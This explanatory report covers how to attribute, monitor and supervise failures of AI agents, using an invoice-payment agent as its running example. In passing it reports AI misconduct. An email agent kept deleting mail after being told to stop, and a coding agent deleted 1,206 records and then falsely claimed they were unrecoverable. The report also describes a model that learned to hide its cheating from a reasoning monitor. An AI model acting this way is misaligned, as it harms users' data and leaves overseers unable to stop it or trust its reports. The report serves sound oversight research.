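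Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. Four concern the course of the run and made up 72.5% of the failures: problems with the environment, misread instructions, bad planning, and earlier errors that accumulate. The other three (false assumptions, forgotten constraints and limited memory) made up 27.5%. According to the paper, planning and memory problems become the dominant causes of failure as tasks get longer.

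A language model assigned most of these categories. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed trajectories agreed with a kappa of 0.61, while the model and one expert agreed with a kappa of 0.84, also on only 40 trajectories. The model may therefore have matched that expert's reading of the categories more closely than another expert would.

Like the list of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, these categories describe a failure without identifying the step that caused it. The currency mistake is a false assumption at step 4 and an accumulated error by step 20. The company still has to find the step where the mistake began in order to fix it.

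### What a useful record contains

A log of messages often contains too little information to identify the step that caused a failure. The TraceElephant dataset also includes the context each agent saw at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *ReplayRCA* that fuller records of this kind improved failure attribution.

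For the invoice agent, a useful record would include the following:

| What to save | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The PDF and the exact context at step 4 | Could the model see the Vancouver address? |
| Tool results | The rate of 0.90, with the time and the currency requested | Did the service return a wrong rate, or did the agent ask for the wrong one? |
| Versions | The model, harness, prompts and skills in use | Did the error begin after an update? |
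| Messages | The reader agent's document for the matcher | Which hand-over lost the address? |
| State changes | The accounts before and after each entry | What does the company have to undo? |

It also helps to record which earlier results each step used. The harness can do part of this automatically. The one in *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, links every tool result to the call that produced it. Someone investigating the €11,160 payment could then follow the links back from step 20 to the conversion at step 11 and the currency at step 4, without reading the steps in between.

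### Replaying a run from an altered step

A complete record shows the order in which things happened, but not which step caused the failure. To test whether step 4 caused the overpayment, the company can restore the run to the moment before that step, enter "12,400.00 CAD" instead, and let the agent continue. It has to do this in a copy of its systems so that the agent does not send another payment.

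One successful replay after repairing a step is not enough evidence that the step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *MASIF* compared replays that repaired a suspect step with replays that left it unchanged. In four of seven configurations, substantially more of the failed runs succeeded with the repair. In another, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed with the step unchanged, and repairs had no clear additional benefit.

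Canale and Soulis build this comparison into their score. For a replacement action *a*′ at step *t*, where the agent originally took action *a*,

causal repair = (success rate after *a*′) − (success rate after repeating *a*).

The agent continues the task five times after each action. If the invoice agent always pays correctly after the entry in Canadian dollars, but only once in five runs after the entry in US dollars, the repair scores 100 − 20 = 80 points.

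The comparison also shows that the misspelled name at step 2 did not cause the failure. The agent reads the currency correctly at step 4 about 70% of the time whether it has corrected the name or repeated the misspelling, so the true difference is zero. Looking only at the corrected runs would make the correction seem to rescue most of them. With only five continuations of each kind, though, chance could easily produce a measured gap of 20 points or more. Canale and Soulis avoid much of this problem by using only failures in which the agent rarely recovers on its own.

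Their tasks resemble the invoice task. Agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop, where one overlooked fact can change the right action. The 62 failed runs average 66 steps. A model is given each run, is told that it failed, and may replace one action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. When the researchers forced a strong model to make its change at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the shortcut of choosing the last step, which works on some labelled datasets, does not work here.

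A high score shows that a change at that step works, but the trouble may have begun elsewhere, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. For example, requesting the Canadian rate at step 10 would score as well as correcting step 4. To find the decisive error, the company would have to test the suspected mistakes in order and stop at the first one whose correction makes a difference.

A replay also has to restore everything that affected the original run. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and check that every result is identical before they change anything, which is possible because their simulated shop has no randomness of its own. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should measure how accurately they have restored a run before they make causal claims. In one of their tests, restoring the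 saved position in a stream of random numbers made all 24 cases match the live run. For the invoice agent, the copy of the exchange-rate service would have to return the rate from the day of the payment.

### Monitoring a run in progress

Explaining a failure after an agent has made a payment is too late to stop the payment. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour while agents work. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every use of a tool, along with the time and tokens used. Small neural networks learn from more than 2,000 normal runs to reconstruct these measurements and the meaning of the agents' text. If they reconstruct a new run badly, the monitor raises an alarm. One model call then classifies the problem, and another identifies the first agent responsible.

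The detector takes less than 0.06 seconds, while the fastest language-model judge takes more than eight. In tests where half of the runs were faulty, its average accuracy was 75.0%. It caught 76.8% of the faulty runs and raised a false alarm on 26.7% of the normal ones. Accuracy varied by kind of failure, from 94% when a website contained malicious instructions to 48%, no better than guessing, when someone had planted false information in the agents' database.

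False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the invoice agent gets 15 of its 300 monthly invoices wrong. At the average rates, the monitor would catch about 12 of them and raise 76 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues report that the classification step removes about 60% of false alarms. That would leave about 30, but the step might also dismiss some real failures.

The monitor would probably miss the Vancouver invoice, because the agent used the usual tools, took the usual time and wrote the same kind of text as it does for an American supplier. If similar mistakes had gone unnoticed in the training runs, the monitor would have learned to treat them as normal. According to its designers, it is also not built mainly to find verification failures.

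A language model could instead read the run and judge its content. In a second test by Canale and Soulis, a supervisor model sees each irreversible action before the agent takes it and may replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run will fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of five as a live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best supervisors. A company therefore cannot rely on how well a model explains past failures when choosing a live monitor.

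### Whether an agent's written reasoning explains its actions

Many trajectories contain the model's reasoning before each action, and a Reflexion agent also writes an explanation after a failure. These texts may not show why the agent acted as it did. A model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice, and it may attribute a failure to the exchange rate when the real problem was the currency.

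In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models had little need to write out their reasoning on such questions, so the figures may differ for longer tasks.

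A model's written reasoning can help a monitor even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they trained the model too strongly against the monitor, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention. In 2026, developers reported that written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring their models.

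A company can test an agent's stated reason much as it tests a suspected step. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes only what the model reads at one decision, and compares the results. Suppose the invoice agent writes at step 4 that the total must be in US dollars because the supplier's earlier invoices were. The company can remove those invoices from the context and run step 4 another 20 times. If the agent records US dollars just as often, the earlier invoices probably did not determine its choice, unless something else in the context was enough to produce the same answer.

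## Human supervision and correction

Finding the step that caused an overpayment helps with later invoices, but it does not stop the original overpayment. A clerk who supervises the invoice agent can intervene before payment by changing its plan, refusing an action or stopping the run. Whether this prevents a wrong payment depends on what the clerk can see and how carefully they still check each decision after reviewing hundreds of similar ones.

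### Six points at which a person can act

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of agents into steering, real-time monitoring and auditing afterwards. The table breaks these practices down further for the invoice agent.

| What the clerk does | What the clerk sees | What the clerk can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Everything | Time before the run starts, and the effort of foreseeing problems |
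| Answers a question | The agent's question, such as which dollar an invoice means | The entry in doubt and all later steps | An interruption to other work |
| Approves an action | One proposed action | That action | One decision per approval gate, while the run waits |
| Interrupts | The steps as they happen | All remaining steps | Continuous attention |
| Undoes a step | The steps already taken | Whatever the system can restore | Repeating the later steps that relied on it |
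| Reviews the result | A confirmation that €11,160 has gone out | The company's records and future invoices | Checking the invoice and recovering the money |

Each option can miss the currency mistake. The agent's plan might contain the line "Record the total", which looks harmless unless the clerk remembers the Canadian suppliers and adds a currency check. The agent asks no question at step 4 because it has not noticed that the currency is uncertain. An approval request for the entry "12,400.00 USD" helps only if the clerk can see the invoice beside it.

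An interruption has to reach the harness, because a message to the model may have no effect. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta whose email agent began deleting emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but the deletions continued until she ended the process herself.

Undoing a step also requires reliable information about what the system can restore. In another case Huang recounts, a coding agent deleted 1,206 records from a user's database and wrongly told him that they could not be recovered. The clerk should therefore check the accounting system's history instead of asking the agent.

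### Magentic-UI

Microsoft researchers built a prototype, *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), that offers most of these options in one interface. It adapts Magentic-One, the team of agents that produced the long logs in Who&When, and makes the user a member of the team. The agents can browse the web, write and run code, and work with files.

Before the agents act, an orchestrator asks about anything unclear in the task and writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or request changes in a message, and must accept the plan before work begins. During the run, the user can pause the agents, take over their browser and hand it back. The orchestrator can assign a step to the user, though it is instructed to try the other agents first.

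An "action guard" decides which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance:

- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. The harness carries it out.
- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The harness asks the user.
- **Possibly irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model decides whether to ask the user, because one click may open a menu and another may place an order.

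When the run ends, the user can read the answer, look through the steps and screenshots behind it, and ask follow-up questions.

### What a helper added

Mozannar and colleagues used 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark to measure the value of human help, with a language model playing the user. The agents ran on GPT-4o. In one version, the simulated user was a stronger model. In the other, it was also GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each question.

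| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with a plan for each question | 51.9% | 10% |

The researchers describe these gains as a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real user can step in at any time. However, the simulated user with the plans had an advantage, because the plans often contained the correct answer. This user supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the agents failed to give one, and gave the answer away on about 6% of the questions that the agents did answer. These cases could account for much of the gain of 21.6 percentage points. Unlike a real user, a simulated user also never gets tired or busy.

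In a separate study, 12 people each used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices for an aquarium, all at the same time. Most edited plans to add their own preferences. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve any payment before it was made.

Four participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. A clerk who notices at step 15 that the currency is wrong needs the same function to correct step 4 and repeat only the steps that depend on it.

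Participants did not always correct the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was not getting the aquarium's prices from the official website, but trusted the result anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. That may be sensible for recipes, but a clerk who applied the same standard to a payment would let the error through.

Participants also preferred to let tasks run in the background, which makes it harder to know when to interrupt. A long running time can be a sign of failure. On WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's median time was 114 seconds for successful runs and 237 seconds for failed ones. A clerk could check unusually long runs first, but this would not help find the run with the wrong currency, which would take no longer than any other.

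### Fewer gates in better places

A company has to decide where its invoice agent should wait for a clerk's approval. The agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, and the clerk corrects every error they catch. The catch rates in this comparison are hypothetical.

If the clerk approves all 20 steps and catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance of a correct run is

(0.98 + 0.02*c*)²⁰.

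If the clerk sees only the proposed payment, with the original invoice beside it, and catches a share *c* of the wrong runs, the chance is

0.98²⁰ + (1 − 0.98²⁰)*c*.

| Arrangement | Hypothetical catch rate | Correct runs | Decisions for 300 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | | 67% | 0 |
| Approve all 20 steps, with little attention | 30% of wrong steps | 75% | 6,000 |
| Approve all 20 steps, with close attention | 70% of wrong steps | 89% | 6,000 |
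| Approve the payment, with the invoice in view | 70% of wrong runs | 90% | 300 |
| Approve the payment, with only a summary in view | 10% of wrong runs | 70% | 300 |

If catch rates are equal, one gate does about as well as 20. The case for fewer gates is that people can pay more attention at each one. If every approval takes 15 seconds, 20 of them take five minutes per invoice. With a single gate, the clerk could instead spend two minutes comparing the payment with the invoice and save 15 hours a month. The clerk would need to catch only 26% of wrong runs there to match 20 careless approvals.

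With a single gate, the clerk can also make more mistakes before the review does more harm than good. Only one step in 50 contains an error, so under the break-even condition for revision, a clerk who catches 30% of the wrong steps must spoil fewer than 0.6% of the right ones. At the payment gate, a third of the runs contain an error, so a clerk who catches 70% of these could spoil up to 35% of the correct payments.

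The gate before payment matters most because it comes after almost all the opportunities for error and before the only action the company cannot reverse. A gate at step 11 cannot catch a mistake made at step 15. Huang points out that a user may approve 47 operations in a row without ever approving their overall outcome. In the invoice task, the clerk first sees the combined effect of the earlier steps in the proposed payment.

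An early gate is worth adding where the agent is known to be weak. In the earlier example, the agent that often misreads the currency gets 69% of invoices right. A clerk who catches 70% of the currency errors at step 4 raises this to 89%. A second gate before payment, with the same catch rate, raises it to 97%. The 97% figure assumes the two reviews miss different errors, which is optimistic if the same clerk does both.

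### How people supervise coding agents

Detailed evidence on supervision in everyday use comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how Claude Code users changed their habits as they gained experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
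| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), which suggests that many of those who did so were following the work. In another 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

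Claude Code also stopped to ask users for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered users a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have asked at the right moments.

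Other figures in the report support requiring approval only for some actions. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A company that required approval for those actions alone would have to review about one call in 125. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, probably because approving every step becomes impractical as tasks grow.

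These data don't measure how many errors users caught. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who quit after 10, so the trend may partly reflect which users stay. Claude itself classified the interactions. Most of the detailed evidence concerns software development, where tests can reveal mistakes that someone doing clerical work would have to find by reading.

### What approval prompts catch

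Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They may think harder about a whole plan than about a single command, though a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste.

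A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

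| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring these testers to approve every action as well would have blocked almost nothing that the classifier didn't already block.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the invoice agent asked for approval at all 20 steps, its clerk would reach 50 prompts during the third invoice. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

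The project was not the testers' own, so they had less at stake than a clerk spending the company's money. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. The experiment does not show how many safe commands auto mode blocks by mistake, which a company would need to know to apply the break-even condition.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The 89% block rate also has little bearing on the Vancouver invoice, because the classifier is meant to detect dangerous actions, and a payment to a known supplier is what the company asked for.

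### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

The experiment measured attention over one session, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage lasts longer. They say that people who supervise agents gradually lose the abilities they need to supervise them well, and that current agent design makes the loss worse.

They argue that an overseer has to follow the agent's plan, understand its current state and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Users have to do this while pursuing their own goal, using a long record that grows faster than they can read it. Under these conditions, users tend to rely on quick judgements. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, in which seeing the system's answer first shifts their own judgement towards it.

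The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in a 1983 paper. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to take over when it fails. A clerk who has not processed an invoice unaided for a year may no longer notice that a supplier in Vancouver should bill in Canadian dollars.

Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could affect training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries over ones that expose problems. They present this as a possibility and do not report measuring it in a deployed agent.

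The evidence they cite is of several kinds:

- Studies of automation and AI use have found loss of skill, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance.
- Experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- People who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between regions of the brain.
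- Developers have described losing concentration while they check an agent's output.

This makes the argument plausible, but much of the evidence does not come from long-term supervision of agents. Writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from checking one, and people who report losing concentration have not necessarily lost a skill. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the claim about attention, but it cannot show lasting harm because it did not follow the testers over time.

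The best reply is that people adapt by supervising differently, and stop approving routine commands to save attention for decisions that matter. Anthropic's usage data fit this view, since experienced users stopped approving many actions individually but interrupted almost twice as often. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

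Mitchell and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They write that people learned to judge search results, but that evaluating a page is much easier than tracking a plan while an agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Neither side has decisive evidence, because a rising interruption rate shows that users are active but not that they interrupt the right runs. Researchers could settle more of the question by planting the same errors in runs supervised by people with different amounts of experience, then testing those people again after several months.

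### Keeping the clerk's judgement independent

Mitchell and colleagues reach a different conclusion, but they also recommend reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgement, having programs check the rest, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. They add measures to protect the reviewer's judgement, several of which would suit the invoice task.

The clerk could type the amount and currency from the original invoice before seeing the agent's entry, and the harness would then compare the two. This avoids anchoring and gives the clerk a reason to open the invoice, but it also means the clerk does a little of the work that the company wanted to automate.

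The clerk could process some invoices each month without the agent, to stay in practice. The company should also avoid rewarding the clerk for the number of approvals, because a careful review that stops a payment would then count against them.

Planting errors would let the company measure the clerk's catch rate instead of assuming one. If the company inserts 20 wrong payments into a test copy of the approval queue and the clerk catches 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the clerk may learn to spot the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results.

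These measures have drawbacks for the people they are meant to help. There is early evidence that users dislike interfaces that make them rely less on AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that extra aids for overseers involve trade-offs between understanding the system, workload and the limits of human thinking. A company that adds every recommended check could recreate the overload it was trying to reduce.

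### More messages and apparent agreement

Additions such as debate and tree search can make an agent more accurate but harder to supervise, because they give the supervisor more to read. An invoice run that produces 20,000 tokens contains roughly 15,000 words, which take about an hour to read. Reading every run in full would take 300 hours a month, and a debate at every step could make the record several times as long. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident at OpenAI found that agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than a person could have read as they arrived.

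Summaries give a reviewer less to read, but they omit evidence. A clerk who receives "Order matched. Within limit. Three agents agree." has less reason to open the invoice than one who receives only a number. But the match did not check the currency, and the agents may have agreed because they all misread the same dollar sign or changed their answers to match one another during a debate. The summary should state what each check compared and show any disagreement among the agents' initial answers.

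A reviewing agent can also give false reassurance. Its approval counts as a separate check only if it had access to information that the first agent might have misread, such as the original invoice. A clerk who sees only the word "approved" cannot tell whether it did. A fluent explanation is not enough to show this either, because a model's written reasoning may not describe what influenced its choice.

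### Instructions lost in a summary

Summaries can also remove the clerk's instructions. Suppose the clerk starts a session by telling the agent, "Ask me before you pay more than €10,000." The wrong conversion produces a payment of €11,160, so the agent should ask first. But if the harness summarises the record at step 12 and omits the rule, the agent will pay without asking, and the clerk will assume that no payment exceeded the limit.

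Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how often agents break a rule they were given earlier in a session. In each session, an agent received a rule, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule if carried out. In some sessions the full record stayed in the context, while in others a model summarised it before the final request. A program checked whether the agent's tool call violated the rule.

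Across seven models, the agents never broke a rule when they could still read the full record, but they broke it 30% of the time after one summary. Agents that were given no rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so summarising removed much of the rule's effect. When Chen sorted the summarised sessions by whether the rule had survived, the agents never broke it where it had, and took the forbidden action 38% of the time where it had not.

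Violations of company-specific rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, because nothing in the model's training would make it follow them unprompted. Violations of a spending limit rose by 43 points, and violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's personal data, rose by 6.

It also mattered where the rule was:

| Source of the rule | Rise in violations after a summary |
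|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserves | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Stored memory | 45 points |
| Result of a tool call | 33 points |

The model that writes an agent's summaries can matter more than the model that acts on them, because even a better agent model cannot follow a rule that the summaries omit. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

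Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the average violation rate may be higher than in many products. Violations rose from 7% to 28% when the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15. But long tasks add another risk, because a harness may summarise the record several times. In one test, violations reached 78% after four rounds of summarising.

Huang, a Meta researcher, reported that the same loss occurred outside the laboratory when her email agent's memory system dropped her instruction to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

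Chen's remedy is to "pin" the rule. The harness keeps it out of the text to be summarised and copies it word for word into the context after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and brought ordinary violations back to 0%, and in a test with three models the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Pinning works only for rules that the harness can identify and quote. The company could enforce a payment limit more simply by having the payment program reject any amount above €10,000 until the clerk approves it, which would work even if the rule were missing from the model's context.

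### Screening by agents before a person looks

If people can review only some of an agent's work, the system has to select which cases they see. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, TAO, for medical questions. It imitates a hospital in which a nurse passes difficult cases to a doctor and then to a specialist.

One model chooses the roles a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons and whether the case should move up a tier. A case moves up if any agent in the tier recommends it or the tier agrees on it, unless the next tier sends it back. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision.

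TAO can also call in a clinician. It often did so even when its agents were more than 90% confident, because it had rated the risk high or critical. The same approach would suit payments, where an agent's stated confidence predicts its errors poorly. The invoice system could send every large payment to the clerk, however confident the agent is.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, compared with 57.1% for the next-best methods. Removing the lowest tier reduced TAO's overall safety score most, probably because that tier receives every case. Using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in all three. These last results need some caution because the paper defines lower scores as safer in the tier-removal safety test, yet treats higher scores as better.

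In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised TAO's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The feedback corrected errors without making any correct answers wrong, so it easily met the break-even condition. The starting accuracy was far below TAO's 62.0% on the main triage test, which suggests that these cases were unusually hard.

Screening could let the clerk review a third as many payments with about the same result. Of 300 invoices, the agent gets about 100 wrong. Suppose a screening model flags 80 of these and 20 of the correct ones, and the clerk, with only 100 payments to review, has enough time to catch 90% of the errors among them. The company then pays 272 invoices correctly, or 91%. If the clerk instead reviewed all 300 payments and caught 70% of the errors, the company would pay 270 correctly, or 90%.

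But 20 wrong payments never reach the clerk, and the Vancouver invoice will probably be among them if the screening model reads only the agent's notes. The clerk should also check a random sample of the invoices that the model did not flag. Otherwise the company cannot tell a month with few errors from one in which the model missed many.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's credit. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

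The people in charge must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Huang criticizes the article for never specifying the level at which oversight must operate. A person could approve each database entry or only the resulting payment. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers should be able to do but hardly consider whether they realistically can. For example, a stop button is little help if the agent finishes before anyone understands what it did.

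These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and the later one applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would still decide whether to have a clerk check the agent's work before step 20.
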